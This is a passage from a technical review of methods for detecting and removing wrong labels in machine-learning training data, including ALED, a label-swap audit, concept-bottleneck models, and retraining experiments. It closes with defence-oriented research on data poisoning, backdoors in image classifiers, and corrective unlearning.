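Pickler and colleagues are too generous in describing the winning method as near-optimal in all 17 settings. On tabular fetal heart-rate data, it missed 30.6% of the errors, while a method that clusters examples by how their margins develop during training missed 20.9%. On sensor readings of human activity, it missed 8.3%, while the best method missed 3.9%.

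The rows with different noise rates are also not directly comparable, because flagging at random would miss 91% of the errors at a 9% noise rate but only 60% at 40%. Relative to chance, the results for the aggregated CIFAR-10N labels are therefore better than they look next to the results for the worst labels.

One clothing category had 149 correct labels and 1,185 wrong ones. Most methods did no better than chance on it, as expected when most labels are wrong. In practice nobody knows the noise rate, so the number of examples to flag is a guess.

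### A Bayesian detector

Chaudhry, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Label Error Detection*, look for errors in the internal features of a trained network instead of its final output. Their method, ALED, works for two classes at a time:

1. It takes the features that feed the network's final layer and reduces them to a few dimensions. One dimension runs between the averages of the two classes, and the others are random.
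2. It fits a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to each class with a procedure that limits the effect of outliers, so that a few wrong labels don't distort the fit.
3. It repeats this with different random dimensions, ten times by default, and averages the likelihoods.
4. It flags an example if its features are more than twice as likely under the other class as under the recorded one.

They mislabelled 5% of the images in four medical datasets and compared ALED with confident learning, using a network already trained on other images. The figures are averages over three runs, in per cent:

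| Images | Confident learning, precision | Confident learning, recall | ALED, precision | ALED, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 94.2 | 42.3 | 84.1 | 84.7 |
| Blood cells | 100.0 | 28.9 | 96.3 | 90.7 |
| Retinas | 25.5 | 14.2 | 32.2 | 46.9 |
| Breast images | 0.0 | 0.0 | 28.6 | 7.4 |

ALED found two to three times as many errors as confident learning did on the first three datasets. On the breast images, it found about 2 of 27 errors, probably because there were only 546 training images.

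The comparison may be unfair to confident learning. Chaudhry and colleagues describe training one network per run and mention no cross-validation, and confident learning would miss any wrong labels the network had memorised. Confident learning did better when the network started from random parameters, with a recall of 67.1% on the chest X-rays. ALED's advantage shrank in that case, which fits the explanation that an untrained network's features are less likely to follow a Gaussian distribution.

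The threshold of 2 is permissive. If the classes are equally common and 5% of labels are wrong, the odds that a label is correct are 19 to 1 before looking at the image. A likelihood ratio of 2 reduces them to 19 to 2, so an example just above the threshold has only about a 10% chance of being wrong. The high precision on X-rays and blood cells means most flagged images were far above the threshold.

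### Auditing a model that has memorised its labels

Li and colleagues developed a detector for someone who receives a finished model and its training data but no records of the training. For each example, their label-swap audit computes the gradient of the loss in the later layers, drops the signs and divides by the total. The result, $q_i(y)$, records how the requested change is spread over the parameters when the example has label $y$. The audit compares it with the average $\mu_c$ for each class, using the cosine as a measure of similarity:

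$$m_i(y) = \cos\big(q_i(y), \mu_y\big) - \max_{c \ne y} \cos\big(q_i(y), \mu_c\big)$$

It then finds the most similar other class $a_i$, recomputes the gradient as if that were the label, and flags the example if

$$m_i(a_i) > m_i(\tilde y_i)$$

The rule needs no threshold. It works after the model has memorised the labels because fitting a label shrinks the gradient but changes its pattern much less, and the division removes the effect of size. A crow labelled "raven" still produces the internal activity of a crow, combined with the error signal for "raven". The resulting gradient matches neither class well, and relabelling the image "crow" restores the match.

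In the tests, the models trained until they reproduced almost all of their wrong labels. For a vision transformer trained on the worst human labels in CIFAR-10N, comparing the model's predictions with the labels found at most 1% of the errors, while the audit found 72%. The table compares the audit with confident learning, which used four extra training runs. Most recall values were calculated from the published precision and share of flagged examples.

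| Labels | Share wrong | Audit, precision | Audit, recall | Confident learning, precision | Confident learning, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random errors | 20.3% | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10N, aggregated | 8.3% | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| CIFAR-10N, worst | 39.4% | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-100, human labels | 41.3% | 0.96 | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| CIFAR-10H, one annotator | 5.2% | 0.89 | 0.24 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
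| Food-101N | 19.2% | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

The audit is more precise in every row, but confident learning finds more errors in all but the last. Which is better depends on whether a false flag or a missed error does more harm.

Human errors are harder to find than random ones because they occur on difficult images. In CIFAR-10H, which has about 51 human labels per photograph, 62% of the wrong labels were on photographs where fewer than 90% of people had chosen the true class. The audit found 11–18% of the errors on these photographs and 39% of those on the rest. On text, the audit's average AUC was only 0.72, though scores based on the final model's loss and features did worse.

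Anyone who trains the model can avoid much of the problem by saving an early copy. After two epochs, the ordinary loss had an AUC of 0.98 on the worst CIFAR-10N labels, slightly better than the audit's 0.965 on the final model. The final loss did fairly well in the benchmark for the same reason, because training there stopped when accuracy on held-out data peaked.

The audit needs enough examples to estimate each class average. On CIFAR-100, about 5 examples per class gave an AUC of 0.80 or less, and about 50 per class came within 0.01 of the full-data AUC. CUB, with 30 similar-looking photographs per species, lies between the two.

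There may be an easier way to find wrong class labels in a CBM. Under independent training on CUB, the label predictor $f$ cannot memorise individual wrong labels, as explained earlier, so a mislabelled crow keeps a high loss in $f$ however long training lasts. Comparing $f$'s predictions with the labels should therefore find nearly every random error at moderate noise rates. This expectation follows from the structure of the data, but nobody appears to have tested the comparison as a detector, and it would not work as well on OAI.

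### Wrong concept annotations

The tests above all concern class labels. No one appears to have measured the precision and recall of a detector on a CBM's training data, either for single concept annotations or for whole corrupted concepts. The closest thing to a detector for whole concepts is the check on Broden described earlier, in which researchers inspected the concepts that an image model separated worst. The check found corrupted concepts, but no one counted the ones it missed.

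In principle, the methods for class labels also apply to concepts, since each concept is a classification problem with two classes, the setting ALED was designed for. But many concepts are rare, which makes filtering difficult. If the concept predictor $g$ outputs "absent" for every uncertain case, a filter that flags its disagreements with the annotations will flag correct "present" annotations along with incorrect ones, much as the filter on the fire data removed nearly all the days with fires.

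#### Disagreement within a class

The simplest detector made for concepts flags any annotation that differs from the majority for its class. The earlier majority-vote calculation implies that it should work almost perfectly on Park and colleagues' random flips at moderate noise rates. In the original annotations, Saralajew and colleagues found that about 18% of 1.3 million image–concept pairs conflict with the majority vote, so the detector would flag some 240,000 of them. Many of these annotations are correct. Wing and tail concepts are especially often out of view and also agree less with the vote, so the detector would tend to flag annotations that correctly mark a hidden feature as absent.

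On the voted data, where birds of the same species never differ, the rule flags nothing.

*Attributes in Multiple Facial Images* (2018) applies the idea to people instead of species. It groups the photographs of 1,000 people in CelebA and measures how much each attribute varies between pictures of the same person. Predicted attributes varied most for "mouth slightly open", which can change between pictures. Disagreement is good evidence of an error only for attributes that should stay the same.

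Annotators sometimes record which labels they doubt. The CheXpert collection of chest X-rays marks each finding as positive, negative or uncertain, but *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* counts "uncertain" as absent. If the uncertain labels were kept separate, a reviewer could check them first.

#### Predicting one concept from the others

Concepts are often correlated, so the other values in a row can reveal a wrong one. In *Error Detection and Impact-Sensitive Instance Ranking in Noisy Datasets*, Zhu, Wu and Yang (2004) first train a classifier and flag the examples it misclassifies. For each attribute, they train another classifier to predict it from the class and the other attributes, and use it to find wrong values in the flagged examples. They then rank these examples by how informative their wrong attributes are about the class, so that a person can check the most harmful ones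 first.

An error that doesn't change the predicted class never reaches the second step. CUB has 112 overlapping concepts, and flipping one will seldom change the predicted class, so the method would miss most isolated errors. It can also miss related errors. If a worker marks a rufous belly as red, the values for both colors are wrong, and each makes the other look plausible. On CUB's voted data, the class alone determines every concept, so the prediction would add little to a vote within the species.

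*Identifying Incorrect Annotations in Multi-Label Classification Data* (2022) studies a setting closer to modern concept detection, in which each image carries several yes-or-no tags. It scores the quality of the tags and examines the images with the lowest scores. In CelebA, these included images with inconsistent tags for hats, beards and eyeglasses. The pictured examples were chosen from this low-scoring group, so they show that the method can find real errors but not how often its flags on CelebA are right.

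#### Filtering annotations from language models

Li and Huai (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, filter concepts that a language model has proposed. The language model lists features for each class, and an object detector searches each training image for them and gives every match a confidence $t$. The filter keeps a concept if

$$t \ge 1 - \lambda$$

The method chooses one value of $\lambda$ for the whole dataset, using the 20% of the training images that Li and Huai set aside for calibration. The kept concepts have to satisfy three limits on average. They should resemble the image more than the concepts of other classes do, cover the range of concepts proposed for the class, and differ from one another. For each limit $\alpha$, the average loss on the $N$ calibration images must not exceed

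$$\alpha - \frac{1-\alpha}{N}$$

The small correction guarantees that the expected loss on a new image stays below $\alpha$ if the new image is exchangeable with the calibration images, meaning that every ordering of the images is equally likely.

This guarantee doesn't limit the number of wrong annotations, because none of the three losses compares an annotation with a correct one. All three losses fall or stay the same as the filter keeps more concepts, so if the limits are strict, the method lowers the confidence it requires. A photograph that hides a bird's legs gets a worse coverage score unless the filter still accepts a leg concept or a very similar one.

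Li and Huai illustrate the filter with a photograph from which it removes "yellow eyes" as incorrect and "dark grey plumage" as redundant. According to the formulas, though, the filter can remove a concept from an image only for low confidence. The three criteria only set the common cut-off.

The published loss values are puzzling too. The first loss is

$$1 - \frac{\text{total similarity of the kept concepts to the image}}{\text{total similarity of all other classes' concepts to the image}}$$

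CIFAR-10 has nine classes besides the true one. If each has about as many concepts as the true class and the similarities are of similar size, the loss can't be much below $1 - 1/9$, or 0.89. Li and Huai report 0.68, so their code may use a different formula. They give no precision or recall for finding wrong annotations, so the method can't yet be considered a tested way to detect them.

#### A possible test set

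CelebA could provide the missing test. *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2022) reports a manual re-annotation of 12 attributes on which manual annotations were at least 95% consistent. For each attribute, annotators checked at least 500 images originally labeled "true" and at least 500 labeled "false", or about 12,000 values in total. Error rates varied greatly between attributes and between "true" and "false" values of the same attribute, and some exceeded 15%.

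A detector could score the original values, and the re-annotations would show which of its flags were right. This test would leave out ambiguous attributes, on which even careful annotators disagree. Because the error rates are uneven, each concept probably needs its own two thresholds, one for "present" and one for "absent", as confident learning would set them.

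## Retraining after automatic removal

The easiest way to use a detector's list is to delete everything on it and retrain without checking the flags. In published tests, the effect ranges from a 47-point gain in accuracy to a small but clear loss.

### Comparing with random removal

Li and colleagues ran the most careful of these tests, using their label-swap audit. They fine-tuned two pretrained image networks on 11 noisy datasets until the networks had memorised almost all the wrong labels. They then audited the whole training set, deleted the flagged images and trained a new model with the same settings and random seed. They repeated this five times for each of the 22 combinations of network and dataset.

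For comparison, they also trained a model after deleting the same number of images at random. With a fixed number of passes through the data, a smaller training set means fewer parameter updates and less opportunity to memorise, which alone could improve a retrained model. Random deletion has the same side effect but leaves the noise rate unchanged, so any difference between the two retrained models must come from which images were deleted.

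The results below are for one of the networks, a small vision transformer, with all figures in per cent:

| Training labels | Images removed | Wrong labels among them | Accuracy before | After removing flagged images | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% random errors | 19.3 | 98.2 | 90.6 | 98.1 | 90.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 60% random errors | 56.4 | 99.5 | 48.1 | 94.7 | 49.9 |
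| CIFAR-10N, aggregated | 5.2 | 93.3 | 94.6 | 96.3 | 94.7 |
| CIFAR-10N, worst | 29.8 | 97.5 | 72.1 | 89.1 | 73.0 |
| CIFAR-100, human labels | 20.6 | 95.5 | 68.9 | 75.7 | 68.9 |
| CIFAR-10H, one annotator | 1.4 | 90.7 | 96.6 | 97.0 | 96.7 |
| Food-101N, web labels | 14.2 | 72.6 | 80.3 | 82.2 | 79.9 |

Removing the flagged images helped in all 22 combinations, by 11.6 points on average. Random removal changed accuracy by between −1.7 and +1.8 points.

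Models trained on clean labels reached 98.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, 90.8% on CIFAR-100 and 98.1% on CIFAR-10H. Measured against these results, retraining after removal recovered roughly 93–96% of the accuracy lost to the random errors in the table. It recovered much less of the accuracy lost to human errors: roughly 65% on the worst CIFAR-10N labels, 45% on the aggregated ones, 31% on CIFAR-100 and 27% on CIFAR-10H. These shares are imprecise because only the CIFAR-10H comparison uses the same learning rate for clean and noisy labels, and there the errors had lowered accuracy by just 1.5 points. Still, the gap between random and human errors is too wide for the learning rate to explain.

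The main reason for the gap is probably that the audit misses more human errors. Li and colleagues also retrained after deleting the images with the highest loss and after deleting those flagged by confident learning. For the worst CIFAR-10N labels, the share of wrong labels left in the data follows from their figures:

| Images removed | Share removed | Wrong labels among the rest | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
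| None | 0% | 40.2% | 72.1% |
| Random | 29.8% | 40.2% | 73.0% |
| Highest loss | 29.8% | 27.8% | 81.0% |
| Label-swap audit | 29.8% | 15.9% | 89.1% |
| Confident learning | 35.0% | 11.7% | 90.5% |

Accuracy is higher when fewer wrong labels remain. Removal by loss also discarded about 4,600 correctly labelled images, but accuracy still rose by almost 9 points.

On Food-101N, confident learning raised accuracy to 82.3% even though more than half of the images it removed had correct labels. Removing correctly labeled images can therefore do fairly little harm when there is plenty of data. Every method improved accuracy only slightly on this dataset, perhaps because label errors in web images are hard to find, as the benchmark by Pickler and colleagues showed. Cleaning also cannot remove the difference between the training photographs, which come from web searches, and the test photographs,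 which come from another collection.

The largest gains are partly due to Li and colleagues deliberately training past the point where test accuracy peaks, so removal repairs damage that stopping early might have prevented. After two epochs on the data with 60% random errors, the transformer's predictions differed from 61.0% of the labels in an audited sample where 58.4% of the labels were wrong. If it had not yet memorised any wrong labels, about 93% of its predictions must have been right, which is close to the 94.7% it reached after removal and retraining.

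### Chest X-rays and land cover

Chaudhry and colleagues report that cleaning a set of chest X-rays with their detector, ALED, reduced test error by 33.8% in relative terms, averaged over fifty trials. They randomly mislabelled 10% of the training and validation images, trained a pretrained network, removed the images ALED flagged and retrained from the same starting point. The test labels were clean. Confident learning reduced the error by 6.2%, or by 13.5% in a version that uses the network's internal features.

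The experiment had no random-removal control. It also cleaned the validation set used to choose which version of the network to keep, so some of the gain may come from a better choice rather than better training. The benefit would presumably be much smaller on the breast images, where ALED found hardly any errors.

The idea that filtering helps is much older. Brodley and Friedl filtered their satellite data in 1999 and then classified land cover with a nearest-neighbour classifier. Accuracy is in per cent:

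| Labels corrupted | No filter | Majority filter | Consensus filter | Loss recovered by majority filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87.3 | 87.2 | 87.5 | – |
| 3.5% | 84.2 | 87.3 | 87.4 | 100% |
| 6.8% | 81.8 | 86.6 | 86.1 | 87% |
| 14.2% | 76.5 | 85.0 | 82.8 | 79% |
| 21.7% | 71.9 | 80.2 | 77.8 | 54% |
| 29.4% | 67.3 | 75.0 | 72.9 | 39% |

At 3.5% noise, the majority filter restored all the lost performance, although about four fifths of the examples it removed were uncorrupted. Each wrong label does a nearest-neighbour classifier a lot of harm, but removing a correct example from a crowded area does little, because another example with the same label is usually close by.

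At the highest noise rate, the data still had 17.8% wrong labels after majority filtering and 23.5% after consensus filtering. The majority filter gave better accuracy even though it discarded nearly three times as many correct examples. Brodley and Friedl conclude that keeping bad data did more harm in their experiments than discarding good data.

### Google Play apps

*Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (Dobles Montalvan, Mohsen and de Weerd, 2026) found no such benefit. Its dataset describes 870,514 apps by 47 features, such as permissions, downloads and the time since the last update. An app is labeled "removed" if it had disappeared from the store by a second observation, and "stable" otherwise. The aim is to predict which apps break the store's rules, but either label can mislead, because a developer may withdraw a harmless app and the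 store may not have caught a spam app yet.

Three detectors flagged apps for removal. The first flagged apps with unusual features for their label, the second flagged apps whose nearest neighbours mostly had the opposite label, and the third flagged apps that a linear classifier assigned to the other class. The flagged apps were deleted from a training set of 609,359 apps, and a model made of many small decision trees was retrained on the rest. The 261,155 test apps were unchanged.

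The main measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen removed app gets a higher score than a randomly chosen stable one. Unlike accuracy and F1, AUC doesn't depend on a cut-off.

| Apps deleted | Number | AUC | Change | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.7927 | – | 0.7345 |
| Flagged by all three detectors | 5,288 | 0.7924 | −0.0003 | 0.7329 |
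| Unusual features | 30,430 | 0.7909 | −0.0018 | 0.7327 |
| Neighbours disagree | 162,690 | 0.7879 | −0.0048 | 0.7379 |
| Linear classifier disagrees | 185,451 | 0.7695 | −0.0232 | 0.7378 |
| Flagged by at least one detector | 275,254 | 0.7709 | −0.0218 | 0.7396 |

No removal beat the baseline, and other detector settings and a second training procedure gave the same result. Dobles Montalvan and colleagues did not test for statistical significance. The smallest changes could easily be chance, but a drop of 0.023 is too large to be chance with this many test apps.

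F1 rose slightly in the last three rows, but that alone doesn't show that the removals helped. After the examples flagged by the linear classifier were deleted, the retrained model labelled more apps "removed", which raised recall from 0.705 to 0.749 and lowered precision from 0.766 to 0.727. Lowering the baseline model's cut-off would also raise recall and lower precision, without deleting any data.

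#### Were the flagged apps mislabelled?

Dobles Montalvan and colleagues argue that they were. Their strongest evidence is a model trained only on apps that all three detectors had flagged. Its test AUC was 0.25, so it ranked apps mostly in the wrong order.

But this would happen even if every label were correct. The linear classifier flags the apps whose labels contradict the general pattern, so a model trained only on those apps learns the reverse of that pattern. The same applies to their finding that flagged "stable" apps look like removed ones and flagged "removed" apps look healthy.

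They also compared the labels with the results of two tools that are independent of the detectors. VirusTotal runs many antivirus engines, and Quark Engine rates the risk of an app's code. Among removed apps that at least five engines had identified as malicious and Quark Engine had rated at least a moderate risk, the share flagged by all three detectors was only 0.43 times the share among all removed apps. This suggests that some of the flagged apps disappeared for harmless reasons, but doesn't prove it, because an app can break the store's rules without containing malware.

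### How removal makes a model worse

#### False flags and hard examples

The linear classifier disagreed with 30.4% of all labels. Most of these disagreements are probably classifier errors, because the features do not separate the two groups well. If 5% of all labels were wrong, and the classifier were equally accurate on mislabelled and correctly labelled apps, only about 12% of the labels it disagreed with would be wrong. If 10% of all labels were wrong, that share would rise to about a quarter.

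Dobles Montalvan and colleagues observe that performance falls further as more apps are deleted. But deleting the apps flagged by the linear classifier reduced performance nearly five times as much as deleting those flagged by the neighbour method, although the two lists were similar in length. Once the linear classifier's list is deleted, almost every remaining label agrees with that classifier. The decision trees can then fit the data by imitating it, and they lose the more complex patterns that made them better than a linear model. No experiment has tested this explanation, but it would account for why deleting this list did so much more harm than deleting the others.

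The researchers chose a linear classifier so that the trees would not be used to select their own training data. This avoids one kind of circularity, but the trees' training data then depends on which errors the linear model can detect.

#### Rare classes and class balance

The linear classifier flagged 39% of the stable apps and 24% of the removed ones. Deleting the flagged apps raises the share of removed apps from 56% to 61%. The training procedure weights the classes to correct for imbalance, but weighting cannot replace the deleted stable apps that resemble removed ones, which the model needs to learn where the two groups overlap.

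Brodley and Friedl's bush fire data are an extreme case. The majority filter discarded nearly all the days with a fire, which raised the share of days without one from 72% of the training data to 98%. Filtering still increased a decision tree's accuracy when no errors had been added, because about 70% of the test days had no fire and the tree now predicted "no fire" almost every time. Recall and F1 for the fire grades would have revealed the problem.

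#### Smaller training sets

Losing data does little harm if the dataset is large. When Dobles Montalvan and colleagues trained the trees on subsets of 50,000 apps instead of 100,000, AUC fell by 0.0003. With subsets of 2,000 apps, it fell by 0.020. Removing the apps flagged by the linear classifier before drawing subsets of 100,000 lowered it by 0.025, so losing the hard cases lowered AUC more than training on a fiftieth of the data.

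Automatic removal is more likely to lower accuracy when the dataset is small. Brodley and Friedl's credit data contained 690 applications, 621 of them for training. At 40% noise, the consensus filter removed about 12% of the correct labels and only 24% of the wrong ones. This discarded a sixth of the training data but reduced the noise rate only from 40% to about 37%, and accuracy ended up lower than without a filter.

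#### Errors in the test set

The apps in the Google Play test set got their labels in the same way as those in the training set. If both contain the same kind of mistake, a model can score well by reproducing it. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 test apps have correct labels, and the other 100 are spam apps that the store has not caught yet, so their label is "stable". One model trains on the original labels and learns to call many such apps stable. Another trains on cleaned labels:

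| | Original labels | Cleaned labels |
|---|---|---|
| Right about the 900 correctly labelled apps | 810 | 820 |
| Spam apps it predicts as "stable" | 60 | 10 |
| Spam apps it predicts as "removed" | 40 | 90 |
| Accuracy against the recorded labels | 87% | 83% |
| True accuracy | 85% | 91% |

Cleaning has raised the true accuracy by 6 points, but the test shows a loss of 4.

Random test errors are less treacherous. Let $\alpha$ be the share of test apps labelled "removed" that are actually harmless, and $\beta$ the share labelled "stable" that break the rules. Take a random pair with one app of each label, and let $A$ be the true AUC. If both labels are right, the model ranks the pair as labelled with probability $A$. If both are wrong, that probability is $1-A$. If only one is wrong, both apps belong to the same true class and the order is a coin toss. Adding up the cases gives

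$$A_{\text{measured}} = \tfrac12 + (1-\alpha-\beta)\big(A - \tfrac12\big)$$

With $\alpha = \beta = 0.1$, a true gain of 0.020 appears as 0.016. Random errors shrink the measured gain but cannot turn it into a loss unless most of the labels are wrong.

The measured drop of 0.023 is either real or the result of systematic errors that the training and test sets share. Dobles Montalvan and colleagues cannot tell which, and propose checking a sample of the flagged apps by hand to build a corrected test set. A real loss seems more likely for the linear classifier's list, because removing it also removed a large share of correct but difficult examples.

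Brodley and Friedl also warned in 1999 that if the same process labels all the data, high test accuracy may only mean that a model has learned the systematic labeling errors. The tests that found large gains from removal mostly avoided this problem by adding errors only to the training data or by testing against better labels.

### Relabelling and down-weighting

Instead of deleting a flagged example, one can change its label. Whether the change helps depends on the precision of the flags.

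Take the earlier example of CUB, in which 1% of the concept annotations are wrong and a detector produces about 6,000 correct flags and 33,000 false ones:

| Action | Wrong annotations | Share of the annotations still in use |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6,713 | 1.0% |
| Leave flagged annotations out of the loss | 671 | 0.1% |
| Reverse flagged annotations | about 33,900 | 5.0% |

Reversing the flagged values makes the data five times as noisy as before. It reduces errors only if more than half of the flags are right. Leaving the values out is safer, though it discards 33,000 correct annotations, which may come mostly from rare concepts.

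With more than two classes, the replacement label can also be wrong. The audit by Li and colleagues proposes a replacement for each flagged label. The replacement was correct for 77–93% of the wrong labels in CIFAR-10N, but only 39–65% of those in CIFAR-100's human labels. They retrained only after deletion, so the effect of retraining with the replacements is unknown.

The Google Play study tried both. Dobles Montalvan and colleagues reversed the labels of apps that all three detectors had flagged, using the same detector settings as for deletion. The changes in AUC were:

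| Detector settings | Share of training apps | Deleted | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.9% | −0.0003 | −0.0006 |
| More flags | 3.2% | −0.0022 | +0.0001 |
| More flags, more neighbours | 3.9% | −0.0036 | −0.0055 |

Neither removal nor relabelling is consistently better. The two columns come from different training procedures with slightly different baselines. In an earlier version of the experiment, relabelling appeared to help a little, but the gain disappeared when the researchers used the same validation set for every run.

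People can check the flags, but they also make mistakes. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, corrected the pedestrian labels in KITTI, a set of street scenes for research on self-driving cars. The quickest procedure, in which eleven people answered whether a marked object was a pedestrian, took about 38 seconds of work per object and introduced more errors than it removed. Another procedure, in which people answered separately whether the object was a human and what the person was doing, with extra answers collected for disputed cases, took 78 seconds and introduced far fewer errors.

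Penquitt and colleagues counted these errors by comparison with their own most expensive labels. Many of the objects were ambiguous, so the count depends on what one counts as an error. They did not measure the effect on a retrained model.

Down-weighting is a compromise in which a flagged example stays in the training set but counts for less. If each example has a weight $u_i$ between 0 and 1, training minimises

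$$\sum_i u_i\, \ell_i(\theta)$$

Deletion is a special case of reweighting in which flagged examples get a weight of 0. In the CUB example, giving every flagged annotation a weight of 0.5 would reduce the wrong values' share of the total weight from 1.0% to about 0.6%, compared with 0.1% if the flagged annotations were deleted. It would also preserve half the influence of the correct annotations that were flagged.

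A large network can still memorise a mislabelled example that has been down-weighted. Halving the example's weight halves its contribution to the gradient, but training still moves the network towards the wrong label until the network has fitted it. Down-weighting should therefore work better with early stopping or with a model too small to memorise the wrong labels. None of these retraining studies tested down-weighting, so they don't show whether it works better than deletion.

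Pickler and colleagues also mention discarding only the label and using the example as unlabelled data. Similarly, a CBM's concept predictor can still be trained on an image whose class label is doubtful.

### What separates the gains from the losses

The studies differ in how much the wrong labels had damaged the models. Li and colleagues' networks had memorised 99–100% of the wrong labels in most cases. The Google Play model had little capacity to memorise individual labels, because its 512 trees had at most eight end points each, or 4,096 in total, for more than 600,000 apps. Deleting the wrong labels therefore could not improve it much.

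The datasets also differ in how reliably a disagreement between a model and a label indicates an error. A network trained on clean CIFAR-10 labels misclassifies about 1.6% of the test images. If 9% of the labels are wrong and a detector flags every label that such a network disagrees with, about 86% of its flags are correct. On the Google Play data, where a linear classifier disagrees with 30% of the labels, most flags are likely to be false. Other detectors use more information than disagreement alone, but they are also less reliable when the classes overlap.

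By these two standards, a CBM trained independently on CUB is a mixed case. Wrong species names should be easy to find, but removing them would improve performance little because the label predictor can hardly memorise them. If 5% of the names were wrong and the label predictor kept its 99.8% accuracy on annotated concepts, about 96% of the recorded names that differed from its predictions would be wrong. Using the model's predictions from photographs would work much less well, because they are right only 74.3% of the time and about five in six of the names flagged would be correct.

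Wrong concept annotations do far more damage than wrong class labels, so removing them could help more, but they are flagged less reliably. At 10% noise, Park and colleagues' concept predictor correctly predicted 93.8% of the concepts in new photographs. If cross-validation gave the same accuracy on the training images, about 63% of the predictor's disagreements with the annotations would be real errors. Excluding every flagged annotation from the loss would reduce the noise rate from 10% to below 1%, but the false flags would probably fall mainly on the rare concepts that distinguish one species from another. Average concept accuracy might then improve while the model became worse at telling similar birds apart.

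## Deliberate corruption and incomplete removal

The errors discussed so far were mostly accidents, or random changes meant to imitate them. An attacker can choose the changes to training data that do the most harm, so a small number may be enough to damage a model. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) altered 1,250 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 (2.5%). Test accuracy fell to 69.6%, about 20 points below that of a model retrained without those images. In Li and colleagues' removal tests, random errors in 20% of the same dataset's labels lowered a different network's accuracy by only about 8 points.

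A general loss of accuracy is easier to notice than a targeted attack or a backdoor. A targeted attack changes the model's answer for a few chosen inputs, while a backdoor changes it for any input that carries a trigger, such as a small mark on an image. Ordinary test images have no trigger, so a backdoor may barely change the model's test accuracy.

Some attacks alter only the images and leave every label correct, so a person checking only for wrong labels would miss them. *Delta-Influence* (2024), which uses influence functions against poisoned data, includes one of these "clean-label" attacks in its tests.

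### Manipulated concept annotations

Attackers can manipulate both the class labels and the concept annotations of a CBM. *Guarding the Gate* (Lai, Yang et al., 2024) proposes a defence against attacks in which 5% of the training examples combine a particular pattern of concept values with a false class label. The label predictor $f$ learns to connect the two and later assigns that class whenever the pattern appears. *Multimodal Deception in Explainable AI* (Lai et al., 2026) reports that such data can be statistically indistinguishable from natural data and that a standard backdoor defence fails to detect the attack. A version that works by changing the image succeeded 53% of the time.

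The defence in *Guarding the Gate*, ConceptGuard, does not look for the manipulated examples. It sorts the concepts into groups by the similarity of their descriptions, trains a separate classifier on each group, and takes a majority vote. The table gives accuracy on clean test data and the attack's success rate, meaning the share of inputs with the pattern that the model assigns to the attacker's class. All figures are in per cent:

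| Dataset and attack | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, ConceptGuard | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, ConceptGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, basic | 78.0 | 78.8 | 44.7 | 11.6 |
| CUB, stronger | 78.7 | 78.6 | 89.7 | 17.2 |
| AwA2, basic | 87.9 | 91.2 | 48.2 | 13.7 |
| AwA2, stronger | 88.3 | 91.2 | 63.8 | 9.2 |

Without any attack, the undefended model scored 81.7% on CUB, so the stronger attack lowered ordinary accuracy by only 3 points while controlling the answer for nine in ten inputs with the pattern. ConceptGuard blocked most of the attack but recovered almost none of the lost accuracy.

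Lai and colleagues also prove that small attacks cannot change the vote. A group that contains a manipulated concept can take one vote from the winning class and give it to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two. If the winner has $N_1$ votes and the runner-up $N_2$, the answer is safe against $t$ manipulated concepts as long as

$$t \le \frac{N_1 - N_2}{2}$$

Ties can make the limit slightly stricter. They used four groups on CUB and six on AwA2, so even a unanimous vote is safe against at most two or three manipulated concepts. The attacks in the table changed 20 concepts on CUB and 17 on AwA2. The proof does not cover attacks of that size, so the lower success rates are purely an experimental result.

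The defence's results also depend on the number of groups. With five groups instead of six on AwA2, the stronger attack succeeded 67.5% of the time, slightly more than with no defence. Ten groups kept the success rate below 20% in all four cases but required more training. A developer who doesn't know the attack has no direct way to check whether the chosen number of groups is suitable.

### Corrective unlearning

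Machine unlearning means removing the effect of certain training examples from a trained model. The influence-based edits described earlier are one form of it. Much of the work was motivated by privacy law, under which the people who ask for deletion also specify what to delete.

*Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (2021) flipped training labels, corrected them with several unlearning methods, and concluded that unlearning can mitigate label poisoning. One update took about 21 seconds, roughly a hundredth of the time needed for retraining. The study assumed that the developer knew which labels to correct. It could judge success by accuracy on held-out data because the flips visibly lowered performance on particular classes.

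Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, dropped the assumption that the developer knows all the bad data. Someone who inspects a random sample of a huge dataset will find only some of the manipulated examples. Let $S$ be the training set, $M$ the manipulated examples and $F$ the part of $M$ that the developer has found, so that the fraction found is

$$q = \frac{|F|}{|M|}$$

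If $q = 1$, retraining on $S$ without $F$ gives the best result one can expect, and a faster method succeeds to the extent that it matches that result. If $q < 1$, the retrained model still learns from the manipulated examples that nobody found, so a method that imitated retraining perfectly would reproduce the harm they cause. Methods should instead be compared with a model trained on $S$ without $M$, but only someone who already knows all of $M$ can train that model.

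#### Retraining on what is left

Goel and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with two kinds of manipulation. One put a backdoor in 1% of the training images by giving them all the same mark and the same label. The other, interclass confusion, swapped the labels of half the images in two classes, such as cats and dogs. Either an attacker or annotators who misread their instructions could cause this confusion. The researchers gave each unlearning method between 10% and 100% of the manipulated images, in steps of 10 percentage points, and repeated every run with three random seeds. They measured accuracy separately on affected test images (those with the mark or from the two confused classes) and on all others.

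Retraining did not improve performance on the images affected by the backdoor when less than 80% of the manipulated data had been found. With interclass confusion, performance on the affected images improved steadily as more of the manipulated data was found.

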